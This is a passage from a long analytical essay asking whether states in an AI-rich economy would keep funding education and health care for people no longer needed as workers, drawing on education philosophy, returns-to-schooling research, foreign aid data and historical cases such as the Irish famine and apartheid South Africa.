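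Civic education also requires some agreement about what makes a good citizen. Murphy (2013), in *Against Civic Schooling*, points out that liberal theorists disagree about this. Some think tolerance and respect for democratic rules depend on people thinking for themselves about how to live, while others think someone can be a very good citizen without doing so. A government could settle the matter by teaching obedience, as Prussia did. Gutmann would rule that out. According to *Republican Citizenship* (1988), a review of her book, she holds that schools may not stifle children's critical faculties or exclude any group of children. Within those limits, she welcomes disagreement and wants communities to try different approaches.

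A more serious difficulty is that people in an AI-rich state have less reason to learn how to govern if they take no part in governing. If politicians let AI systems draft laws and voters could not understand them, schools would be preparing pupils for a role that no longer existed. Gutmann could answer that such a society needs civic education more than ever, but its rulers would have little reason to agree.

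Other philosophers begin with what schooling does for the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) lists six capacities that Harry Brighouse, Helen Ladd, Susanna Loeb and Adam Swift think everyone should have. One is economic productivity. The other five are personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy relationships, treating others as equals, and personal fulfillment, and none requires an employer. Autonomy here means being able to make well-informed judgments about how to live. John Rawls objected that by imposing education for autonomy, a state fails to respect religious groups that reject the ideal. Brighouse replies that schools can teach children how to examine the way of life they grew up in without requiring them to do it. Critics also object that people can flourish in so many ways that the goal of flourishing gives teachers no guidance.

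The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge a society by its members' capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as live a long life, read, or take part in politics. A blind child needs more help than a sighted one to learn to read, so equal payments do not produce equal capabilities. This is an argument for providing services such as schools and hospitals rather than cash. The main dispute is about who decides which capabilities count. Nussbaum has drawn up a list, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public debate, even though the public might not choose schooling.

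Learning may also be good in itself. R. S. Peters, the leading British philosopher of education in the 1960s, saw education as an introduction to worthwhile activities such as science and the arts. He denied that benefits beyond learning itself could fully justify education, but he also doubted that the rewards of learning could do so alone. A taxpayer with no interest in astronomy may reasonably ask why she should pay for other people to enjoy it.

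Finally, schools look after children while their parents do other things. This reason for schooling depends partly on labor demand, since parents without jobs could stay home with their children. But many parents would still want time to themselves, and children would still want company. Schools also provide meals, health checks and contact with adults who may notice trouble at home. However, a supervised playground could do much of this for far less money.

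| Reason for schooling | Does it justify making children attend? | Does it justify public funding? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing citizens to govern themselves | Yes, up to a threshold | Yes, up to the same threshold |
| Autonomy and a flourishing life | Yes for basic autonomy, though some parents object | Yes, for every child |
| Capabilities | Yes, for those that adults cannot easily acquire later | Yes, with more for those who need more help |
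| Learning as a good in itself | No | Perhaps for access, as with libraries |
| Looking after children | Only where home is unsafe | Yes, where parents cannot pay |

A reason for making education compulsory does not necessarily require the state to run the schools. John Stuart Mill thought it almost self-evident that the state should require every child to be educated up to a certain standard, but he feared that state schools would make people alike. He proposed that parents choose the teaching, while the state tests the results and helps poor families with the fees. A government could meet his standard with AI tutors and an annual examination.

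These arguments don't settle how many years of schooling a child needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people become rational and informed by degrees, which makes it hard to say how much education they need to reach that goal. A 14-year-old may already read well enough to follow an election. The civic and moral case is strong for primary school and weaker for the last years of secondary school, which is also where industrial demand for skills did most to expand schooling.

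### If a diploma bought no job

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks much of today's schooling is a waste even while there are jobs. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), he argues that employers pay graduates more mainly because a diploma identifies people who were already clever, hardworking and willing to follow instructions, an effect economists call signaling. *Case Against Education*, the Cato Institute's review of the book, quotes his estimate that signaling accounts for about 80% of education's effect on earnings and employment.

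By Caplan's estimates, of every $100 in extra pay that more educated people earn, $45 reflects abilities they had before their schooling, $44 reflects signaling, and only $11 reflects skills they learned in class.

A signal helps one applicant get a job that another would otherwise have gotten. If everyone stays in school longer, nobody stands out any more than before. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes the result as an arms race, in which a job that once required a high school diploma now requires a college degree.

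If Caplan is right, the earlier estimate that a $12,000 school year brings in about $16,500 in extra tax is much too high, because it assumed that all of the pupil's extra pay came from producing more. If only a fifth of it did, and the rest came from signaling that merely moved good jobs from one person to another, the treasury would gain about $3,300. States would then have been losing money on that year, either because they overestimated the return or because they had other reasons to pay. If they no longer needed workers, they would lose little revenue from schooling, but they could still stop believing that it pays for itself, a belief that had helped to keep schools open.

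Pupils who study only to get a better job than their classmates would have no reason to continue once there were no jobs to compete for. Schools would still teach reading and arithmetic, which Caplan accepts are useful, and would still offer company and subjects that people enjoy. Caplan recommends what he calls "educational austerity". According to LSE, he wants children to spend less time on history, art and music, and would relax child labor laws so that more of them could work. This advice would make much less sense without jobs, because teenagers could not work instead of studying, and people with free time might well choose to study history, art and music.

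Caplan's 80% is contested. McPherson, in *The Case against Education*, objects that Caplan defines skills too narrowly, as skills for specific jobs. Yet recent evidence suggests that an extra year of compulsory schooling may add little to earnings, whether through skills or signals. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The Returns to Education*, collected 79 estimates from changes in school-leaving ages and child labor laws. On average, an extra year raised pay by 8.2%. But less precise studies tended to report larger gains, and fewer studies reported losses than chance alone should have produced. Clark and Nielsen conclude that researchers or journals had left out disappointing results, and that the true gain is between 0% and 3%. This estimate applies to teenagers who would otherwise have left school, and the return on teaching a six-year-old to read is presumably much higher.

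### Benefits other than pay

Economists have also used changes in school-leaving ages to look for benefits of schooling outside work. Philip Oreopoulos and Kjell Salvanes made the best-known case for such benefits in 2011. They compared people whom stricter laws had kept in school longer with unaffected people from the same places or born in the same years. Every row of the table except the last uses American data.

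| Outcome | Average | Effect of one more year of school | Effect after allowing for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted in the last national election | 49% | +9.0 points | +8.9 points |
| Divorced | 13.7% | −1.0 point | −0.5 points |
| First child as a teenager (women) | 7.8% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |
| Oldest child behind in school (parents) | 19.9% | −3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Satisfied with life (United Kingdom) | 86% | +4.8 points | +3.5 points |

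By these figures, nearly three-quarters of the gain in life satisfaction did not come from higher income. Caplan was less impressed in his 2011 response on Econlib, where he remarked that high school dropouts were only 7 percentage points less likely than college graduates to be satisfied with their jobs.

Controlling for income does not remove the influence of work. A young woman who expects a career has a reason to delay having children even before she earns anything, and she would lose that reason if nobody was hiring. Schooling may also reduce crime by making it easier to find a job. The James G. Martin Center's *How Could a Professor Make ‘The Case Against Education’?* (2018) reports Caplan's argument that schooling helps the individual in this way without reducing crime overall, because employers look down more on dropouts when nearly everyone else graduates. That stigma would matter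 less without employers. The figures in the table are therefore probably too high for a society without jobs, and they may also have been inflated by selective publication, which Clark and Nielsen found in studies of pay.

People with more education tend to live longer, but the evidence that education is the cause is weaker. *Effects of education on adult mortality* (Balaj, Henson and colleagues, 2024) combined 603 studies covering 59 countries and found that an adult's risk of death was 1.9% lower for each year of education, and 24.5% lower after 12 years than with none. Most of the studies followed more and less educated people over time, so the difference could arise because healthier children stay in school longer. IZA World of Labor's *Do schooling reforms improve long-term health?* reviews studies of new schooling laws and finds that the best-designed studies mostly show little or no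 effect. One of the most careful compared people born a month apart in England and Wales, on either side of the cutoff for a higher school-leaving age, and found no difference in mortality.

Some earlier schooling reforms lengthened lives, especially men's. For men who had reached 81, each extra year of school under a 1928 Dutch law reduced the chance of dying before 89 by nearly three percentage points. IZA World of Labor suggests that the law helped boys by keeping them out of hard physical work, which machines would do in an AI-rich state. Later European reforms seem to have improved older people's memory and verbal fluency, but for men this may be because schooling helped them get jobs and retire later.

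Parents' education may also benefit their children. Earlier research cited by Balaj and colleagues found that each additional year of a mother's schooling reduced her child's risk of dying before age five by 3.0%, and each additional year of a father's schooling reduced it by 1.6%. Much of this benefit would be in poor countries, where more children die young.

The effect of schooling on voting seems to depend on the country and the school. One study found that compulsory schooling had a large effect on turnout in the United States but none in Britain, where officials did more to register voters. Sarah Cohodes and James Feigenbaum compared students who won and lost admission lotteries for charter schools in Boston, which are publicly funded but independently run. Attending one raised the share of students who voted in their first presidential election by about six percentage points, from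 35%. The students who lost the lottery also went to school, so this gain came from the kind of schooling rather than the amount. A government that wanted active citizens might do better to improve its schools than to keep teenagers in them longer.

### Whether these reasons affect budgets

Governments have rarely had to rely on moral and civic reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economic aims have dominated education policy around the world in recent decades. Adult education in England shows what can happen to courses that do not serve those aims. In 2006 the Leitch review, an official inquiry into skills, urged the government to focus on economically valuable skills. Two years later, ministers withdrew about £100 million a year in university funding for students taking a qualification no higher than one they already had. The cut hurt institutions such as Birkbeck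 and the Open University, which teach many adults who study out of interest.

By 2019, real spending on adult education in England was nearly two-thirds lower than in 2003–04, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The institute attributed the fall mainly to the government's decision to stop funding some courses. General austerity contributed to the fall, as did the new emphasis on jobs. Ministers protected a budget for community learning, which included classes that people took for pleasure, but it was about £210 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of national income.

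In 2021 Australia more than doubled fees for many humanities courses and cut them for subjects such as nursing and teaching, in which it wanted more graduates. Few applicants changed their choices, so students evidently cared about more than price, and perhaps about more than pay. The government had still moved its subsidies toward job-related courses.

Voters have broader aims for schools than these policies imply. In a 2016 poll by PDK, an American association of educators, 45% said the main goal of public schools should be academic preparation, 26% chose citizenship and 25% chose work. This suggests that many Americans would still see a purpose in schools if there were no jobs. But academic preparation can also lead to a better job, and the pollsters did not ask how much tax people would pay for each goal.

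Official statements about AI give both civic and economic reasons for education. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, made preserving human agency in a world of automation the theme of its International Day of Education in January 2025. Three months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to promote AI education, largely to prepare young people for the future workforce. In November 2025 the British government announced that citizenship lessons would become compulsory in English primary schools.

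Civic aims are easier to find in speeches and lesson plans than in funding rules. UNESCO does not fund national school systems, and a few hours of citizenship lessons a week will hardly change the cost of a primary school. By contrast, a law Congress passed in July 2025 will withhold federal student loans from college programs whose graduates repeatedly earn less than comparable people who did not attend. A philosophy program could therefore lose access to these loans even if it made its students better citizens.

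### Foreign aid as a measure of generosity

The humanitarian motive is hard to measure within a country because the people the state helps usually also work, pay tax or vote there. Most recipients of foreign aid do none of these things in the donor country, so aid is the closest measure of what states give out of concern alone.

The main donor countries spend a small and shrinking share of their national income on foreign aid. They gave $174.3 billion in 2025, which was 0.26% of their income, down from 0.34% in 2024 (OECD 2026). After inflation, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest annual fall on record, and the OECD projects a further fall of 5.8% in 2026. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark met the UN target of 0.7% of national income.

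Even these figures overstate generosity, since they include money donors spend on refugees at home. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, including funds from European Union institutions, which is more than donor governments gave directly to all of sub-Saharan Africa. European governments have obvious strategic reasons to support Ukraine. Eurodad (2026), a network of European campaign groups, complains that donors now use aid for geostrategic and commercial purposes.

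Suppose that public health care and education cost 12% of national income, which is close to the figure for rich countries, and that governments would give 0.3% out of pure generosity. This would pay for one-fortieth of today's services. If the services cost the same as now and governments kept giving the same share, output would have to grow fortyfold before generosity alone could pay for them. More generally,

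required growth in output = (services' share of income today × change in their cost) / share given

A fortyfold increase would take about 125 years at 3% annual growth, 39 years at 10% and 14 years at 30%. The table shows how the required increase depends on generosity and costs.

| Share of income given | Services cost twice as much | Cost unchanged | Services cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
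| 0.26% (aid in 2025) | 92-fold | 46-fold | 23-fold |
| 0.3% | 80-fold | 40-fold | 20-fold |
| 1.03% (Norway's aid in 2025) | 23-fold | 12-fold | 6-fold |
| 3% | 8-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |

The 3% row may be the most realistic for a state's own population, because people usually care more about fellow citizens than about foreigners. Donors also know that poor countries have their own governments, and they might give more if nobody else would pay. Americans give about 2% of GDP to charity, mostly within their own country, though much of that goes to the donors' own churches and former universities. At 2%, output would have to grow only sixfold.

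AI may make teaching and diagnosis much cheaper, but new treatments could raise the cost of what people regard as decent care. If a government in a much richer future still offered only the hospital care of 2026, its patients would go without cures that others could buy.

The least certain assumption is that generosity would remain a fixed share of income. The share might rise as output grew, because rich people can give away a larger share with less hardship. But donor countries gave about 0.5% of their income in aid in the early 1960s, when they were far poorer, and only about half that share in 2025. The United States cut its aid in 2025 even though its economy grew that year.

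## Populations that were neither needed as workers nor able to vote

Some governments have treated people under their own rule no more generously than donors treat foreigners. These cases matter for the claim about AI because the people had lost, or never had, both of the usual protections against neglect, namely being needed as workers and being able to vote.

The claim combines two possible causes. People replaced by AI would no longer be needed as workers, and they might also lose political influence if their protests and votes no longer had any effect. If not being needed is enough for people to lose their schools and hospitals, even a healthy democracy would let those services decline. If they must also lose political influence, protecting elections could matter more than protecting jobs. The table sorts some historical cases by these two conditions.

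| | Political voice | Little or no political voice |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed as workers** | White South Africans under apartheid: well-funded schools and hospitals | Black South African miners: food, beds and medical care while employed, and little for their families |
| **Not needed as workers** | Unemployed South Africans since 1994: cash grants, and free schools and clinics of uneven quality | Irish laborers in the famine, people removed to South Africa's homelands, disabled people in Nazi Germany: destitution or death |

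### The Irish famine

In 1845 a blight began to destroy Ireland's potato crop, which was almost the only food of about three million people. By 1852 about a million of the island's 8.5 million people had died, and at least another million had emigrated. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, probably the richest state in the world.

The poorest laborers grew potatoes on tiny plots, often paying the rent with their labor. Many landlords thought they had too many of these tenants and wanted to use the land for cattle, which needed few workers. Since 1843 landlords had also owed the local poor tax on their smallest holdings, so evicting a family lowered their tax.

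The British government first imported American maize and then relied on public works, because ministers believed that food given without work would make people idle. In March 1847 more than 700,000 people were building roads and breaking stones, often for wages too low to feed a family. The government then opened soup kitchens, which by July were feeding three million people a day. The scheme cost about £1.7 million, or 11 shillings for each person fed. Ministers closed the kitchens that autumn and made Irish taxpayers fund relief through the workhouses. A new rule denied help to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre, so families with more land had to give it up to get food.

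The government stopped a cheap program that worked. Over the whole famine the Treasury spent about £8 million, much of it originally as loans, which was less than 0.5% of national income a year. A decade earlier, it had paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. British taxpayers who could vote were tired of paying for Ireland, while only about 45,000 people in Ireland could vote by 1850.

The Irish poor did have some political representation, and there was some demand for their labor. Ireland elected 105 members of Parliament, though most of them represented the interests of property owners, and employers in Liverpool and Glasgow hired many of the Irish who arrived there. Beliefs also shaped relief policy. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who ran relief, saw the famine as an act of Providence that would reform Irish society, and many politicians thought that interfering with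 the grain trade would make the shortage worse.

### Sen on famine and democracy

Amartya Sen argued that famines happen when people lose the means to obtain food, even if there is enough food. As many as three million people died in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, although Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime inflation had raised the price of rice far beyond what rural laborers could afford. In Calcutta, the authorities and large employers supplied cheap rice to factory workers and officials, whom the war effort needed. Neither group could vote the British out, so their different treatment is good evidence that being needed can protect people who have little political power.

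Sen also argued that political voice can protect people who have lost their livelihoods. He wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports starvation, and an elected government risks losing office if it ignores those reports. India has had no famine on Bengal's scale since independence. During a severe drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state employed up to five million people on public works.

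Malawi is a marginal exception, since it had elections and independent newspapers in 2002, when hunger killed at least several hundred people. Sen himself pointed out a more serious limit. In 1989, Jean Drèze and Sen estimated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine of 1958–61. Indian voters punished governments for letting people starve, but not for letting children go underfed year after year. A school that gets slightly worse every year is more like chronic hunger than famine, so Sen's argument gives much less reason to expect that voters would prevent it.

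### The Nazi killing of disabled people

Nazi Germany had neither a free press nor competitive elections when it began killing disabled people in 1939. By August 1941 the program's staff had gassed 70,273 adults, most of them patients in psychiatric institutions. Doctors selected victims using forms that recorded what work each patient did. Historians who examined surviving files found that patients who did useful work in the institution were much more likely to survive.

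The regime justified the killing partly by what Germans paid to keep disabled people alive, which it publicized in posters and school arithmetic problems. The program's statistician calculated that the deaths would save 885 million marks over ten years. That comes to about 1,260 marks per victim per year, and the total saving each year was less than a tenth of 1% of Germany's national income. Such a small saving cannot explain mass murder. The Nazis believed that disabled people were weakening the German race and had been sterilizing them by force since 1934.

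On August 3, 1941, Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill unproductive people, it could also kill anyone who grew old and any soldier who came home disabled. Copies of the sermon spread across the country, and three weeks later Hitler ordered the gassing to stop. Protest was probably one reason, although the program had also reached roughly the number of deaths its planners had intended. Staff went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, until the end of the war. Estimates of the total number of victims start at about 200,000 and rise to 300,000 when they include people killed in occupied countries.

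The patients could not pressure the government, but their relatives and fellow Catholics could, because Hitler needed their cooperation in the war. In a state that needed hardly anybody, a bishop's congregation would have less influence. The case is also an imperfect guide to the claim about AI, because killing people takes a different kind of motive from the neglect that the claim predicts, which comes from governments wanting to save money.

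### South Africa's homelands

Apartheid South Africa allows a closer comparison, because the same government ruled people in very different positions. It reserved about 13% of the land for the African majority as ten "homelands". Officials said Africans would have political rights there, and the government used this as a pretext to deny them a vote in the rest of the country.

From 1960 to 1983, the South African government forced 3.5 million people to move. According to Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals*, the largest group were farm laborers, most of whom had lost their jobs to machines. In other countries such people moved to the towns, but in South Africa the law prohibited this. In a 1967 circular, the government described the Africans it wanted to send to the homelands as "superfluous to the labor market". It intended to make the homelands independent so that it would no longer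 have to pay for their residents' welfare.

Some of the people who had to move were still needed as workers. The Surplus People Project's 1983 count, cited in *Population Relocation and the Law* (Haysom and Armstrong 1984), includes about 1.1 million people who had to leave farms and another 834,000 who had to move under a law that segregated residential areas. Many in the second group kept their jobs in the same city. The government itself created some of the surplus on farms, where official boards ordered farmers to dismiss workers they did not immediately need.

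Evans (2025) reports in *Apartheid and the Bantustans* that an estimated 2.5 million people went to new settlements in or near the homelands between 1960 and 1980. The population of Qwaqwa, one of the smallest homelands, grew from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982. The first families to arrive in such places found one-room huts and no running water, sanitation or health care. Many infants died of malnutrition and contaminated water. Most of the new residents were women, children and old people, because officials deliberately removed people they considered unproductive.

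Conditions improved somewhat once outsiders knew about them. A priest, Cosmas Desmond, published a book on the settlements in 1971, and in 1974 a documentary showed audiences around the world children's graves at one of them, Dimbaza. The government responded by building more houses and bringing factories to the homelands. Being politically useful to the government also helped. It wanted Kaizer Matanzima, who led the Transkei homeland, to support its plans. He objected to mass resettlement there, so the government sent most of the people it removed in that part of the country to neighboring Ciskei instead.

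### What apartheid spent on pupils

Hendrik Verwoerd, the minister responsible for African affairs, told Parliament in 1953 that the wrong kind of schooling would give Africans hopes that South Africa would not let them fulfill. Fiske and Ladd (2004), in *Elusive Equity*, quote his view that Africans should not rise "above the level of certain forms of labour". The state therefore matched African schooling to the jobs it allowed Africans to do.

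The South African government held down spending on African education by limiting the budget in advance. From 1955 the treasury paid a fixed sum each year into a separate account for African education and added four-fifths of the general tax on Africans, according to Brand (1984). Enrollment was rising quickly, so the fixed sum had to cover more and more children. African pensions also fell relative to white pensions, from 25% of their value in 1948 to 15% in 1960.

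Politicsweb's *What do we spend on schooling* reproduces the figures that ministers gave to Parliament for 1968–69.

| Pupils | State spending per pupil, in rand | Compared with African pupils |
|---|---|---|
| White | 228 | 15.8 times |
| "Coloured" (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) | 71 | 4.9 times |
| Indian | 70 | 4.9 times |
| African | 14 | – |

Voting rights can explain why white children received the most, but not why Indian and "coloured" children received five times as much as African children, since no parents in these three groups could vote for Parliament by then. City employers hired many Indian and "coloured" people for semiskilled jobs, which may have given the state a reason to educate them better. But apartheid also ranked them above Africans, and the figures cannot show how much each factor mattered.

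The gap then narrowed while Africans still could not vote. Van der Berg (2014), in *The transition from apartheid*, finds that social spending shifted markedly toward black people from the mid-1970s. Fiske and Ladd report that by the last years of apartheid, white pupils received two and a half times as much as urban African pupils and three and a half times as much as those in most homelands. Industry was running short of skilled white workers in the 1970s, black workers struck in large numbers in Durban in 1973, and the Soweto school uprising of 1976 frightened the government. Labor demand and fear of revolt can therefore raise spending on people who cannot vote. Children in the homelands gained less because they were less useful to employers and lived further from the cities.

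### Miners and their families

Black miners could not vote either, and they had no effective legal right to bargain through a union until the 1980s. But the gold mines depended on them. The companies housed them in crowded compounds, fed them enough for heavy work and built hospitals. So many recruits died of pneumonia in the early twentieth century that one mining group brought the British bacteriologist Almroth Wright to Johannesburg in 1911 to test a vaccine. Death rates later fell steeply.

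The mining companies needed workers but still paid them little. The economist Francis Wilson found that black miners' real cash wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911. Haysom and Armstrong explain how the homelands helped employers keep wages low. A miner's wife and children stayed there and grew some of their own food, so the company could pay him enough for one person rather than a family. The company also had no reason to fund a school for his children, since the mines wanted unskilled men and could recruit them from all over southern Africa.

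The care also ended when a man could no longer work. Mines routinely sent miners with silicosis or tuberculosis home to areas with few doctors. Several companies agreed in 2018 to pay about 5 billion rand (then roughly $400 million) to former miners and their families, after lawyers spent years building a class action. By then the miners could vote and had access to the courts.

The miners' experience suggests that demand for labor protects access to health care and education less than the claim about AI sometimes implies. It secured medical care for the workers themselves, but whether it secured schooling depended on the kind of labor employers wanted.

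### South Africa after 1994

Unemployment was already high when all South Africans got the vote in 1994, and it has risen since. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 31.9%, or 42.4% including people who wanted a job but had given up looking. Millions of South Africans have never had a formal job. If being out of work were enough to make people lose public services, unemployed South Africans should have lost theirs.

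South Africa increased its support for poor people after apartheid. It introduced a grant for poor children in 1998 and gradually raised the age limit from 7 to 18. In 2025 the country had 63 million people, and the state was paying about 19 million grants a month to children, old people and disabled people, plus another 8 or 9 million to unemployed adults. Grants cost around 3.5% of GDP. Nattrass's *The Post-Apartheid Distributional Regime* describes the old-age pension as especially redistributive and other social spending as favoring the poor.

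The payments reflect the public's ideas about who deserves help. The pension was worth about 2,315 rand a month in 2025 (roughly $130) and the child grant 560 rand. Healthy adults of working age got nothing until the 2020 pandemic, when the government created a temporary grant that it has repeatedly extended. At 370 rand a month (about $21), it is less than half of what the official statistics agency says a person needs for food alone. Unemployed adults can vote and outnumber pensioners, but they have won much smaller payments.

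Schools and clinics now reach nearly everyone in South Africa, but their quality is uneven. The 1996 constitution gives people an unqualified right to basic education, and most pupils attend schools that charge no fees. The government spends about 25,000 rand ($1,400) a year on each pupil. Yet in an international test in 2021, 81% of fourth-graders could not read well enough to understand a simple text. Soudien (2024) attributes the lasting inequality to poverty, a weak economy, and compromises made in 1994 that left privileged schools largely intact.

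South Africa's HIV policy shows that an elected government can fail badly at health care and later recover. President Thabo Mbeki's government delayed HIV treatment, as the court case over nevirapine showed. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Mbeki's party still won about 70% of the vote in 2004, but activists, courts and rivals within the party eventually changed the policy. South Africa now treats about six million people for HIV, more than any other country, and many of them have no job. Life expectancy has risen from about 54 years in the mid-2000s to about 66.

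The vote does not fully explain the expansion of services, since van der Berg finds that much of the shift in spending happened before 1994. The period after 1994 does show that a state can keep expanding cash support and medical treatment for people whom employers do not want. The evidence that it can do the same with good schooling is much weaker.

### Li and Ferguson on surplus populations

The anthropologist Tania Murray Li asked in a 2010 essay, *To Make Live or Let Die?*, why anybody would keep such people alive. Marx thought the unemployed were useful to capital as a reserve of workers who held down wages. Li argues that many people who lose their land today are not useful even in that way, because companies want the land but don't plan to hire the people on it. She gives the example of highlanders in Sulawesi, Indonesia, who are not helped by new factory jobs in China.

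Capital has no reason to protect these people if it does not need them, so Li concludes that protection has to come from politics. She contrasts parts of India, where left-wing parties and popular movements won food rations and guaranteed public work, with Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of suspected communists in 1965–66 and destroyed the organizations that might have made similar demands. Li agrees with Drago and Laine that economic interest will not protect people without work, but she leaves open what the state will do, since that depends on who organizes.

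The anthropologist James Ferguson is more hopeful. In *Give a Man a Fish* (2015), he sees southern Africa's grants as the start of a new politics of distribution. Governments there had long promised to train the poor for jobs. Ferguson points out that a man who learns to fish may become an unemployed fisherman, since the fishing industry already has more boats and workers than it can use. Giving people money means accepting that the jobs may never come. The grants also support people who don't qualify for them, because most people in the region depend on others in their families and neighborhoods (Cameron 2017, *Book Review Symposium*).

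Ferguson thinks such payments could eventually rest on what he calls a "rightful share", the idea that citizens own their country's wealth together and are entitled to part of it, as shareholders are to a dividend, regardless of what they have done or what they need. South Africa has not adopted this principle. BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, notes that the region's grants go mainly to the elderly, the disabled, and women and their children, which is close to the old idea of helping those who cannot work. The grant for unemployed adults is a very small step toward Ferguson's idea. His argument is also about cash, so it gives little reason to expect that states would keep providing schools.

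### Racism, conquest and poverty as other explanations

These cases suggest that people do worst when they have neither work that others need nor a political voice, and that having either gives some protection, but prejudice could also explain the pattern. In most of the cases, a dominant group already despised the people it neglected. Racism led white South Africans to deny Africans the vote, keep them out of good jobs and underfund their schools, so these three things would have occurred together even if none had caused the others. British officials had similar prejudices about the Irish. People replaced by AI might face less prejudice, because they would include the relatives and neighbors of those in power, at least at first, and many would belong to the same ethnic majority.

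In the Gulf monarchy of Qatar, foreigners make up more than 90% of the workforce, and the economy could run with few of its citizens. Those citizens also have hardly any say in government. Yet they receive free schooling and health care and well-paid public jobs, while the migrants who do most of the work receive far less. If benefits depended only on whether the state needed people's work and whether they had a political voice, the migrants would receive more than the citizens. Qatar's rulers regard citizens as their own people, rely on their loyalty, and have so few of them that they can provide generous benefits at little cost. An AI-rich state could treat its population the same way, but it would have to support everyone rather than a small minority of residents.

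Lack of money only partly explains why these populations received so little. South Africa could not afford to give everyone what it gave white people. It had about 2.5 million African pupils in 1969, and raising spending on each to the level for white pupils would have cost roughly 5% of GDP. But it could have afforded running water at Dimbaza, and Britain could certainly have afforded to provide soup. A state made rich by AI could fund decent services more easily than either country, but that would not give it a reason to do so.

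Disasters are also better documented than adequate treatment, so anyone searching for neglected populations will find mostly terrible cases. The comparison is strongest where the same government treated two groups differently, as in Bengal and South Africa. It is a much weaker guide to how often states would abandon people they didn't need.

### The Indian Health Service

Neglect can persist in a rich democracy when it affects few people. Carvalho compares people whom AI might displace with colonized peoples. Native Americans, for example, had land that settlers wanted more than their labor. Tribes gave up land in treaties that often promised medical care in return. The federal Indian Health Service now serves about 2.8 million people, less than 1% of the American population.

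The Mercatus Center's *Increasing Funding for the Indian Health Service to Improve Native American Health* cites a federal comparison of spending per person in 2017.

| Federal program | Spending per person, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Indian Health Service | $4,078 |
| Medicaid | $8,109 |
| Federal prisons (health care) | $8,600 |
| Veterans' health care | $10,692 |
| Medicare | $13,185 |

These figures exaggerate the gap in care, because many of the agency's patients also have Medicaid, Medicare or private insurance. They may be the latest available, since a fact sheet from the Indian Health Service (2024) gives the same $4,078 for 2023. Still, the agency's patients are in worse health than other Americans. ASPE, a research office in the US health department, reports that 8.93 of every 1,000 American Indian and Alaska Native infants died in 2020, compared with 5.43 in the whole population. American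 Indian and Alaska Native life expectancy was 65.2 years in 2021, according to testimony to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Underfunding contributed to these outcomes, but so did poverty, remoteness and the pandemic.

Native Americans do not fit neatly in the table, because they can vote and their labor is worth as much to employers as anyone else's. But their health care shows the weakness of a legal promise to a small group. Medicare and Medicaid must pay for all covered treatment their patients receive, while Congress decides each year how much to give the Indian Health Service. When money for outside specialists runs short, clinics may have to ration referrals, according to the National Tribal Budget Formulation Workgroup's *The Federal Trust Responsibility to Tribal Nations* (2025). Federal prisoners have even less political influence than Native Americans, but since 1976 the Supreme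 Court has held that the Constitution forbids deliberate indifference to prisoners' serious medical needs.

Tribal leaders on the workgroup asked for $73 billion for 2027, about ten times what Congress provided in 2024. That would be some $26,000 for each person served, compared with a national average of $14,570 in CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2023 Highlights*. The request is a poor measure of the shortfall because the difference is partly due to buildings, water systems and administrative costs. But the actual budget is far below the national average. Congress approved $8.05 billion for 2026, according to Native News Online's *Indian Health Service Funding $54B Short Needed to Fully Fund the Agency*, or less than $3,000 a person.

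The budget grew by 69% between 2013 and 2024, and the White House has asked for another $1 billion for 2027. A small electorate with treaties, lawyers and some sympathy in both parties can win increases without ever catching up. If AI left most adults without work, they would have far more votes than Native Americans do. But if it first displaced people in a few districts, a national majority that still had jobs could underfund those districts' clinics for decades without losing elections over it.

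## Schools and hospitals in regions that lost their jobs or people

Factory towns and mining districts are the closest precedent for AI displacing workers in a few places first. Many lost most of the jobs in their main industry within a decade or two, but their residents still lived in rich democracies and could vote. What happened to their schools and hospitals depended heavily on who paid for them.

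### Who pays when the local tax base shrinks

When a large employer closes, local wages, shop sales and property values fall, so a council that taxes any of these collects less. Grants from the national government, or from a state government in a federation, may replace part of the lost revenue.

Suppose two towns each have 1,000 pupils and a school budget of $10 million. One raises 80% of the money locally and the other raises 20%. Central grants, paid per pupil, cover the rest. Then each town's tax base halves while its tax rates stay the same.

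| Spending per pupil | Town that raises 80% locally | Town that raises 20% locally |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Local tax base halves | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Local tax base halves and a fifth of pupils leave | $7,000 | $9,250 |
| Local tax base and central grants both halve | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The first town could restore its budget by doubling its tax rate, but that might drive away more businesses and home buyers. When pupils leave, fewer children share the local revenue, but each child's share may buy less, because a school's heating and head teacher cost as much with 800 pupils as with 1,000. The last row shows that central funding protects a town from a local disaster but not from a national one.

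### American towns that competed with Chinese imports

American imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared the effects across 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties whose residents mostly work within the group. Areas that made furniture or toys faced far more competition than areas whose products China did not export. They used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China rather than by American demand.

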